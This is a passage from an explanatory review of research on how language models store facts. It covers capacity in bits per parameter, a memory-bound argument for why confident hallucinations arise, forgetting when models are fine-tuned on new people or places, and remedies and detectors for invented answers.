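| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
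| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The work city adds no information because it follows from the employer. The model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to someone. With 100,000 people, this adds about 10.6 bits per person by a simplified formula, bringing the total for their biographies to about 5.8 million bits.

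A model can learn part of a fact. If it gives Anya Briar Forger's university a probability of 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 300, it has learned log₂ 300 − log₂ 30, or 3.3 of the 8.2 bits needed to identify it. Allen-Zhu and Li add up what the model has learned about names and values, ignore the filler words around them, and divide the total by the number of parameters.

They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, with 1,000 exposures to each fact. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. By this measure, a model needs only about 3.2 million parameters to store the facts about 100,000 people. The model that answered 9.7% of the questions in Part 3.1 had 124 million parameters, so limited capacity can't explain its failures.

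A model's capacity depends on its training as well as its size. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the best models held only about 1 bit per parameter. Other text in the training data can reduce the amount learned much further. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens described other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. After 100 exposures, the models had learned up to 20 times less about the people of interest than models trained without the extra text. Starting each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Extra text that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm.

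The parameters were 16-bit numbers during training. Rounding them to 8 bits afterwards had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

These figures measure what models store rather than what they can retrieve, so even models given one fixed biography per person reached almost 2 bits per parameter. With varied biographies, fine-tuned models could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored. Only models filled to their limit did noticeably worse on questions, by a factor of about 1.2.

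Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found a similar limit using random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Even with up to 40,000 exposures, their models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets. They also report that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses for each token. But a wider model also needs a larger table of these lists, which contained 99% of the parameters in their biggest test. When all parameters are counted, capacity levels off at about 2 bits per parameter.

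*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a higher figure, 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, for random sequences of tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range and estimates the size of models with secret parameter counts from their factual knowledge.

None of these figures measures what a model gets wrong when it runs out of room. A model with room for half of its facts could store half of them completely and nothing about the rest, or it could store only part of every fact.

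### Recognising facts with too little memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this choice as a problem of membership testing. In their setup, a small random selection from a very large set of plausible claims are facts. A program with limited memory reads all the facts, then receives claims one at a time and scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Every claim outside the selection counts as false, so a program with enough memory could judge every claim correctly. The monofact bound concerns truths missing from the training text, but this setup has none.

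A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom invented in 1970, is a simple program of this kind. Suppose it has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and each cell initially contains a 0. A hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles its input, turns each claim into two cell numbers. Storing a fact sets its two cells to 1. The filter later accepts a claim if both of the claim's cells contain a 1.

| Claim | Cells | What happens |
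|---|---|---|
| Forger studied at MIT | 2 and 7 | The filter stores it |
| Lind studied at Oxford | 4 and 7 | The filter stores it |
| Forger studied at Yale | 3 and 7 | The filter rejects it, because cell 3 is still 0 |
| Forger studied at Oxford | 2 and 4 | The filter accepts it, although it is false |

The filter never rejects a fact it has stored, because no later step sets a cell back to 0. But it sometimes accepts a false claim because other facts have already set both of the claim's cells to 1. In return, it needs much less memory than a full list of the facts.

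### The price of each fact

Guo and Li prove how much memory any such program needs. Let P(s) be the share of facts that receive score s, and Q(s) the share of non-facts that receive it. Then

memory per fact ≥ Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s))

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result holds in the limit where facts are numerous but make up a tiny share of the plausible claims. Some programs come arbitrarily close to this minimum, so no higher bound is possible.

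Suppose a program accepts every fact and a quarter of the non-facts. Only the score for acceptance contributes to the sum, which is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25), or 2 bits per fact.

A long numbered list of random rules shows why 2 bits per fact are enough. Each rule accepts any given claim with a probability of 1/4, so it accepts three particular facts with a probability of 1/64, and it takes about 64 tries to find a rule that accepts all three. The program then needs to store only that rule's number, which takes about 6 bits, or 2 per fact. But the rule also accepts a quarter of all other claims. Stricter rules would accept fewer of them, but finding one that accepts every fact would take a longer search, so its number would take more bits to store.

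### Why the best errors are confident ones

Guo and Li next consider programs trained with log loss. A fact with score x has a loss of −ln x, and a non-fact with the same score has a loss of −ln(1 − x). Apart from trivial cases, they prove that for any given average losses on facts and non-facts, exactly one arrangement of scores needs the least memory:

- Every fact gets the same score, x.
- A fraction q of the non-facts also get x.
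- All other non-facts get 0.

The memory per fact is then log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the share of non-facts that the program can't tell from facts. With 2 bits per fact, q is 1/4, and each extra bit halves it, so with 10 bits it is 1/1,024.

If training gives facts and non-facts equal weight, the loss is lowest when x = 1/(1 + q), which is 0.8 for q = 1/4. This score is calibrated, because in a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, 80% of the claims that receive it are true.

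Comparing this arrangement with two simpler ones shows its advantage. The program in the second row uses 4 bits for each of half the facts and stores nothing about the rest, so it uses 2 bits per fact on average. The last column adds the average loss on facts to the average loss on non-facts.

| Strategy | Scores of facts | Scores of non-facts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
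| Store half of the facts | 0.89 for about 53%, 0.33 for the rest | 0.89 for 1 in 16, 0.33 for the rest | 1.09 |
| Recognise all facts | 0.8 | 0.8 for 1 in 4, 0 for the rest | 0.63 |

Forgetting increases the loss greatly because the program can't distinguish most of the forgotten facts from ordinary non-facts. It has to score every claim in that group 0.33 in case the claim is true, which adds to the loss on nearly every non-fact. With the best arrangement, the rejected group contains no facts, so scoring its claims 0 adds no loss.

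### What a threshold can't remove

Rejecting every claim that scores below a threshold, a common remedy for false answers, fails here because facts and the wrongly accepted non-facts have exactly the same score. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts both groups, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects both.

A program designed to reject some facts can do better. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a limit for any threshold. If the scores contain at most R bits of information per fact and the program accepts a share a of the facts, then in the same limit of rare facts

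share of non-facts accepted ≥ 2^(−(R + h(a))/a)

where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). For R = 2, the program accepts at least 25% of non-facts if it accepts every fact, about 15% if it accepts 90% of the facts, and 1.6% if it accepts half.

To get close to the lower figures, the program has to use its memory differently from the start, because setting a stricter threshold on a program already optimised for log loss isn't enough. But Guo and Li show that, as the number of possible claims grows without limit, no program can eliminate false acceptances unless it has unlimited memory or rejects every claim.

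### Random strings and real book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the prediction on two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. In each of 30,000 training steps, the model scored all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, with labels showing which were which. Guo and Li also varied how much weight the loss gave to facts.

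In most runs, the facts clustered around a high score, and a noticeable share of the non-facts scored about as high. When the loss gave little weight to facts, the scores in both groups spread out, which the theory doesn't predict. Giving facts more weight improved their recognition but sharply increased the number of non-facts with high scores.

Guo and Li measured the fit by comparing the divergence between the two groups' scores with the smallest divergence that allows the same average losses. The actual divergence was about 12% higher. In one run with equal weights, it was 1.81 bits per fact, and the minimum was 1.61. At 1.61 bits, the best arrangement gives about a third of all non-facts the score of a fact. The 12% measures how close the scores come to the ideal pattern, not how efficiently the parameters store the strings. But the amount stored, close to 2 bits per parameter, also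 agrees with Part 3.3.

The theory fit less well when facts were common. When they made up 30% of the possible strings, the overhead rose to between 40% and 45%. The description of the main runs is inconsistent because it gives a share of about 0.3%, but 15,145 strings would be a far smaller share of all possible 15-letter strings. Either share is small enough for the theory to be a reasonable approximation.

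For the second experiment, Guo and Li used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. One set of facts contained 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and another contained 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue. The false ISBNs began with the same four digits as real ones and had valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their format.

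Across 12 runs, the overhead was between 14% and 22%, with no clear difference between random numbers and ISBNs. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off. In one ISBN run, the scores contained about 3.4 bits per fact. Even an ideal program with that much memory would give about 9% of the false ISBNs the same score as real ones.

The LoRA additions held 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth as much as the small transformers. A parameter count can therefore greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

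### How scarce is memory in a large model?

A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits at the rate in Part 3.3. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

Guo and Li argue that the memory left for arbitrary facts is much smaller. Learning grammar and other regular patterns reduces the training loss more than learning a rare person's birthday, so models learn the patterns first, and common training methods such as weight decay discourage pure memorisation. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. For rarer people, the models wrote grammatical profiles with false details.

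Xu and colleagues add that general rules and individual facts compete for the same memory. In their experiments, adding facts that follow from rules did not always help a model recognise facts that don't follow from them, although larger models handled both kinds more easily.

These arguments make a shortage plausible, but they don't measure how much memory any large model uses for rare facts. Pan and colleagues' result could also come from too few exposures, since models store much less when each fact appears less often in training (Part 3.3).

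### From judging claims to answering questions

In both of Guo and Li's experiments, the model is given a claim to judge, and its training data includes false claims labeled as false. The small transformers were trained on about 450 million of these false claims. Ordinary pretraining text contains no comparable set of false statements labeled as false.

The mix of true and false claims also determines how confident the program is in its errors. The example's score of 0.8 assumes that facts and non-facts have equal weight. If only one claim in 300 were true, as when someone tries every university for Forger, and the loss weighted facts and non-facts in that proportion, the best shared score would be about 0.013. A quarter of the non-facts would still be indistinguishable from facts, but the program would not be confident in any of them. The theorem therefore guarantees that some non-facts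 score the same as facts, but not that this score is high.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse a task closer to ordinary questions. A model has to name one of K equally likely answers and can't abstain. If it has r bits of memory for each fact it read, and r is less than log₂ K, the lowest possible share of wrong answers about those facts, D, satisfies

log₂ K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1) = r

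For 300 universities, the model needs 8.2 bits per fact to avoid errors. With half that memory, at least 38% of its answers are wrong. If it stored half of the facts perfectly and guessed the others, almost 50% of its answers would be wrong. Here too, an ideal model would spread its memory over all the facts instead of dropping some.

To test this idea, researchers taught Qwen3-8B random names, each paired with one of ten labels, using a LoRA adapter of fixed size. The model made errors about the names it was taught more often as the number of names grew. When it has completely lost the correct label, such an error is an invention, even though the model read every fact.

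### Does forgetting show up as uncertainty?

In Guo and Li's setting, reducing memory lowers the best program's score for all facts equally, from about 0.999 at 10 bits to 0.8 at 2 bits. The non-facts it accepts score just as high, so a user can't rely on a low score to spot the facts the program had no room for.

For open questions, by contrast, the counting method in Part 3.3 implies that pretraining doesn't force a model that is short of memory to be confidently wrong about people it has read about. Suppose a model has 4.1 bits for each person's university, half of what it needs. It could store half of the universities perfectly and give all 300 options equal probability for everyone else. Or it could narrow each person's university down to about 17 candidates, each with a probability of about 6%. Both strategies give an average loss of 4.1 bits, the lowest possible with that much memory,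 and neither makes the model confidently name a wrong university.

Recognising that a person is unseen takes memory, because checking whether a name appeared in training is itself a membership test. Wang and colleagues leave this memory out of their main bound, which assumes that the model can tell which questions its training covered without using any. For 100,000 people with 160 million possible names, perfect recognition would take about 12 bits per person, slightly more than the simplified formula gives. If a model used only 2 bits per person and still recognised everyone it had read about, it would mistake at least about a quarter of unseen names for familiar ones. Pretraining does little to encourage even that much memory use, since the text doesn't mark any names as unknown.

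This could help explain the confident errors that Zucchet and colleagues observed. Their model's average confidence about unseen people could mask a difference between names the model treats as familiar and names it treats as new. Plotting its confidence for each unseen person separately would show whether the names fall into these two groups.

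## Why does training on new people damage memory of the old ones?

A model that learns new facts can start giving wrong answers about old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They fine-tuned it on 6,142 questions and answers about real people, places and works, such as where someone was born. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned every answer.

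The effect on old facts depended on whether the model already knew the facts it was trained on. When it already knew all the training answers well, it still got 98.4% of the best-known test facts right after 50 passes. When every training fact was new, its accuracy on the same test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end. The training and test questions had no subjects or answers in common, so the new facts didn't contradict the old ones.

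The damage came late because the model learned new facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When half of the training facts were new, accuracy on the full test peaked at 43.0%. By then the model had learned most of the familiar facts but few of the new ones. Accuracy later fell to 38.8%. Across all the training runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

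Here K is the share of the training set made up of familiar facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for new facts. Learning another 10% of the training set therefore raised accuracy by about 0.7 points if the facts were familiar and lowered it by about 0.8 points if they were new.

The training also damaged the model's recall on kinds of question that were not in the training set. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. But the largest drop on these other kinds of question was 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds used in training.

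Gekhman and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and most later work on the subject uses the word the same way. If the model still stores the fact, these errors are misrecall rather than invention. Gekhman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning could instead have erased the fact, and they did not try to separate the two cases.

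### Sorting facts by repeated prompting

To find out which facts were new to the model, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question before fine-tuning with ten different prompts. Each prompt began with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

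| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Correct with all ten prompts | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Correct with some prompts | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Correct at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

As a check, the fine-tuned models were tested on unknown facts that had been kept out of fine-tuning, and they answered at most 3.2% correctly. This confirms that the models could not produce these facts, but they may still have stored them, since the *Inside-Out* probes showed that a model can store a fact it fails to produce. A lucky guess can also make an unknown fact look weakly known.

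With invented people, researchers can be certain which facts are new to the model, because they control its training data. Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts but decided against it, because most new facts in practice concern subjects already in the training data, whereas an invented person has an unfamiliar name. They could have attached false facts to real people, but a false birthplace for Barack Obama would conflict with what the model has learned, so it would test how models revise facts rather than how they add them. Because invented names are unfamiliar, experiments on invented people are worth repeating with real facts, as some later researchers did.

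### A collapse within a few hundred steps

After their small model had learned about 64,000 invented people, Zucchet and colleagues trained it only on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The average loss for the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, but the model still got some of their attributes right.

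They also tested replay, which means mixing biographies of the original people into the new training data. Replay reduced the final damage and helped the model recover facts, but it didn't prevent the early collapse.

Further training does not always damage what a model has already learned. In another run, Zucchet and colleagues trained the model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. Its accuracy on the other 120,000 reached about 50%. When they trained it further on only those 120,000, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 70%, with no sudden collapse. The collapse therefore seems to depend on the people being new.

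Zucchet and colleagues write that early fine-tuning erases much of the model's knowledge, but also noticed that performance on the original people sometimes improved again without replay. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies this recovery with synthetic biographies. Recall of the old facts collapsed when training on new facts began. It returned as training continued on the same new facts, then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so it must have stored them throughout the collapse. Its wrong answers during that time were therefore misrecalls, though the later decline may be a real loss.

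The paper traces the collapse to what it calls a common shift. Removing this shift in models trained from scratch prevented the collapse. How long the collapse lasted depended on how quickly the model learned the new facts, not on the number of training steps. Whether the old facts came back also depended on the new answers. When only where these answers lay was changed, the model forgot the old facts steadily instead of collapsing and recovering.

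### When one attribute is entirely new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested whether the damage stays within one kind of fact. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, contains 3,000 invented people with English first names and Chinese surnames. Each person has a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They used 1,000 of those 2,000 people for fine-tuning and the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people in the dataset stayed new to the model.

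They fine-tuned a baseline model on questions about familiar people only. They then trained four variants, each with the questions about one attribute replaced by questions about new people. The questions about the other three attributes still concerned familiar people. The test measured what each model could recall about the 1,000 familiar people whom the fine-tuning data left out:

| Attribute | Accuracy of the baseline | Accuracy when training used new people for this attribute |
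|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy more than halved for every replaced attribute but changed by about 3 points or less for the others. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The baseline had not learned all the biographies well enough to answer questions about them, so the drops in accuracy are more informative than the levels.

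Larger models were no less prone to this forgetting. In shorter training runs, models with 8 and 32 billion parameters lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy on the affected attribute. Forgetting also occurred with real facts, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 37% on average. This partly addresses the concern that invented facts behave differently from real ones.

In another test, Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute with new facts. They kept the remaining familiar examples in some runs and removed them in others. When they kept the familiar examples, accuracy fell slowly until new facts made up most of the examples, but when they removed them, even a few new facts caused severe damage. They conclude that an attribute is most at risk when all the training examples for it are new.

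However, removing the familiar examples also takes away the model's practice in answering such questions from memory. A control model with no training questions about the attribute would show how much of the damage comes from this lack of practice.

Adding familiar facts late in training repaired much of the damage. Dang and colleagues first trained a model on new facts about all four attributes, then on familiar ones. When familiar facts made up 20% of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on familiar facts. The same facts helped less when they were shuffled throughout training. Adding them late helped even with an attribute they didn't cover.

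The late examples were about people who weren't in the test, so they couldn't have retaught the model the test answers. The model must have kept most of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, which makes those wrong answers misrecalls.

### Realistic names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues varied the names of invented places while keeping everything else the same. Some were realistic names made by recombining parts of real ones ("Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place to a random real country and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B between 1,000 and a million of these facts. The model learned all the facts in every case.

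They then tested the model on which countries real places are in, using only places it had reliably matched to their countries before. Accuracy dropped by 39 points from its peak after training on a million facts about realistic names, compared with about 4 points after a million facts about identifiers.

To test whether the damage increases gradually with similarity, the researchers replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the made-up names and those of real cities.

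| Names in the training data | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues found that the answers mattered much less than the names. With a million realistic names, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, made-up countries or identifiers. With a million identifiers as names, it fell by about 4 points in all three cases. They compared how far accuracy fell, not whether it recovered during training, so this result may not conflict with the finding in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that the position of the answers matters.

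### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations, which predict different results:

| Explanation | How new facts cause errors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the fact | All new facts do similar damage, whatever the names look like |
| Capacity | New facts take up room that old ones needed | Damage grows with the number of new facts and affects old facts broadly |
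| Interference | Learning a new fact changes the answers for similar names | Damage is greatest for old facts about similar names |

Of the possible explanations, limited capacity fits the results worst. At about 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 3 billion bits. Assigning a million places to about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 million bits, plus some for recognising the names. Limited capacity also wouldn't explain why a million identifiers did less damage than 10,000 realistic names. And in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the model learned many more facts about people it had already seen without a collapse.

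The identifiers are also evidence against a general habit of answering without knowledge. Each one trained the model to answer a question about something it had not seen before, yet its memory of the old facts hardly got worse. However, the model could have learned this habit only for strings that look like identifiers. The experiment doesn't rule out a habit that spreads only to similar names, because that would produce much the same pattern as interference, including the gradual increase in the table.

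Interference predicts the effect of the names directly. Kaplan and colleagues describe it with a simplified memory that learns by adjusting a score for each possible answer. If the answers don't overlap, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old name by

step size × (target − predicted probability) × overlap between the names

The target is 1 for the answer being taught and 0 for every other answer. Suppose the training data place Bergadena in Greece, but the model gives it a probability of 0.90 of being in Italy and 0.02 of being in Greece. With a step size of 1 and an overlap of 0.7 between Bergadena and Milan, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69, and Italy's falls by 0.90 × 0.7, or 0.63. Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by about 1.32. After enough steps like this, the model will say that Milan is in Greece.

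If the model had instead given each of 50 countries a probability of 0.02, Italy's lead would have shrunk by only 0.70. So training does more damage when it corrects a confidently invented answer about a new name. This fits the account by Zucchet and colleagues, who attribute part of the collapse to the model's unjustified confidence about people it has not seen. It could also explain why further training on familiar people caused no collapse, if the model was less often confidently wrong about them.

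The simplified memory does not explain everything. Over many new facts, it predicts that the disturbance to an old fact grows with

√(number of new facts) × typical overlap

If the similarities in the table measure the overlap, this gives 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 for a million identifiers and 100 × 0.71 = 71 for 10,000 realistic names. The identifiers should have done more damage, but accuracy fell by about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the realistic names. Either the overlap that matters is much smaller for identifiers than these similarities suggest, or the explanation is incomplete. Kaplan and colleagues present the explanation as qualitative. It predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much.

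More direct evidence comes from inside the model, where Kaplan and colleagues measured how far representations of old places moved during fine-tuning. In the first pass, while the model was learning the form of the task, these representations moved by about 5% whether the names were identifiers or realistic. The shift then stayed at about 5% with identifiers but grew to about 11% with realistic names.

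The results of Dang and colleagues suggest that the wording of questions matters as well as names. They trained models on reasoning tasks about new people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and then tested other versions of the tasks on familiar people:

| Test task | Words shared with the training task | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
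| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

Asking whether the birth year is even changes the meaning of the question but hardly changes its words, and the damage to these questions was almost as large as the damage to close paraphrases. The damage therefore depended more on wording than on meaning. In the experiment with made-up places, every question had the same wording, so only the names could make a difference. Both results are consistent with damage spreading between inputs that the model represents similarly.

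A habit tied to certain questions may still explain part of what Dang and colleagues found. On average, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 52% after one pass through the data, 54% after three and 49% after 20. The model had learned only about half of the new facts after three passes, but over 95% after 20. If storing new facts caused all the damage, the damage should have grown as the model learned more of them, as it did in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. A few familiar facts were also enough to repair the damage quickly, which looks more like reversing a change in how the model answers than restoring many separate memories.

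Interference best explains the difference between realistic names and identifiers. When a model learns about new people and learns to answer questions at the same time, a habit limited to certain questions probably adds to the damage.

### Attention or feed-forward layers?

Zucchet and colleagues locate the damage in the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold most of a model's facts. They found that attention patterns hardly changed while the model trained on 4,000 new people. They also reproduced the main results in a small network without attention layers, which learned to match 8,192 random lists of numbers, standing in for names, to 30 possible answers. Training it on new pairs caused the same early collapse as in the language model, and replay had a similar effect in both. So a feed-forward memory is enough to produce the collapse, although the collapse in a language model could have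 other causes as well.

Dang and colleagues measured how strongly the model attends to a person's name when it begins to state the fact, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. The more new facts the training data contained, the less the model attended to the name and the more mistakes it made. To test whether the change in attention causes the mistakes, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. Accuracy then fell much less, both for the affected attribute and for the real facts from Wikidata.

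The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Zucchet and colleagues compare attention during fine-tuning with attention at the start, while Dang and colleagues compare a model trained on new facts with one trained on familiar facts. Training on familiar facts increases attention to names. When Dang and colleagues applied the penalty to the baseline model, it prevented most of this increase, leaving attention to names 9.2% lower than without the penalty. Some of the "weaker" attention may therefore be attention that did not increase, which is compatible with attention patterns staying stable during fine-tuning.

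The tasks also differ. Zucchet and colleagues' small model saw only biographies before and during fine-tuning, so training put little pressure on it to change where it looked for information. Dang and colleagues' model was much larger and was learning to answer questions. Attending to a person's name would help it answer correctly if it had already stored that person's university. If it had stored nothing about the person, the name would be less useful, and training would probably encourage less attention to it.

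The penalty is weaker evidence about attention than it seems. An attention layer's output depends on earlier layers, including the feed-forward ones, so a penalty that keeps this output stable also limits changes to those layers. On the Wikidata questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

Kaplan and colleagues tested this more directly by training only some of the layers. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model kept 78.2% of its old facts, compared with 78.0% when they trained everything. The damage can therefore occur without changes to the attention layers' own parameters. But attention patterns can still shift when those parameters are fixed, because changes in the feed-forward layers alter the attention layers' inputs. Such changes could have caused the weaker attention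 that Dang and colleagues measured.

The evidence therefore favours the feed-forward layers as the main source of the damage, with attention as one way the damage reaches the answer. Attention patching, which Zucchet and colleagues used to study pretraining, could test this by giving a damaged model the attention patterns it had before fine-tuning. If the model then answered correctly again, the cause would be attention; if not, the problem would lie elsewhere.

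### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested several remedies on real facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it had known well. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these old facts peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points.

The most successful remedy was self-distillation. It works as follows:

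1. Train the model on familiar facts for one pass, so that it learns the form of the task.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model.
3. Continue training on both familiar and new facts, with a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy.

| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
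| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Training on familiar facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut forgetting to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well. In the experiment with made-up places, protecting the probabilities of the frozen copy's 76 most likely tokens was enough, while protecting 76 random tokens did nothing. This fits the interference explanation, in which old facts are lost when a plausible competitor, such as Greece, becomes more likely than the right answer.

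The method requires developers to know which facts are familiar to the model before they start, and to compute the frozen copy's probabilities for every training example. A stronger penalty protects old facts better but makes the model learn new ones more slowly.

Training only the attention layers preserved slightly more old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. The method is therefore useful only for teaching a model a task or a style, and even then it may work less well. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions, another model rated its answers better than reference answers 47.2% of the time after attention-only training, 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.3% after self-distillation. These differences are small, since repeated tests of the same model varied by 1 or 2 points.

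It's also unclear whether attention-only training works in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that training all of the attention parameters is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only one group of them can be trained at a time. But in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, training all of the attention parameters worked as well as training any single group.

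Most of these figures describe facts that the model knew well, and accuracy fell more on facts it knew less well. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on "maybe known" facts from about 64% to 43%, while self-distillation kept it at about 58%. Leaving new facts out of the training data, another remedy that Gekhman and colleagues suggest, doesn't protect everything either. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on "weakly known" facts dropped from about 16% to between 4% and 5%.

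## Can invented answers be detected or replaced by "I don't know"?

A developer who can't stop a model from inventing facts can try to flag the inventions, or train the model to say "I don't know" instead. Both approaches need a signal that differs between people the model has learned about and people it hasn't. Confidence is the obvious candidate, since Zucchet and colleagues found that their model was less confident on average about unseen people. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang and colleagues tested such signals on people whose names make the answer easy to guess.

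### When the surname suggests the answer

Half of the 20,000 invented people appear in pretraining, and a person's surname determines an attribute, such as birthplace, with probability ρ. At ρ = 0, birthplace does not depend on surname.

The researchers then asked for birthplaces and tried five detectors on the answers:

- Perplexity is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability of the answer's tokens. If "Carnegie" has a probability of 0.40 and "Mellon" 0.99, it is 1/√(0.40 × 0.99), or about 1.59.
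- Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
- Window entropy does the same within a short stretch of text.
- The attention score condenses the model's attention patterns into one number.
- Linear probes use the model's internal state.

The detectors had to separate answers about seen people from answers about unseen ones. For models trained from scratch, the unseen people were made by changing seen people's middle names, which made the test hard. For SmolLM2-1.7B, which learned the biographies mixed with ordinary web text, the unseen people were new people with random names. That test should have been easier, both because the names were random and because SmolLM2 had trained on questions about all the seen people.

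The main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen invented answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer about a seen person, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0. As ρ rose, their scores fell sharply in both kinds of model, and by ρ = 0.9 most were of little use. A simple calculation shows why one might expect this. Suppose a model is equally confident about all seen people and about a share ρ of unseen people, and clearly less confident about the rest. Then

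AUROC = (1 − ρ) × 1 + ρ × 0.5 = 1 − ρ/2

which is 0.55 at ρ = 0.9. The measured curves need not follow this line.

The clue can also be in the wording of the question. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tied this wording to one attribute, the person's profession. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly without this link, but the separation collapsed as the link grew stronger.

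### Is the confidence misplaced?

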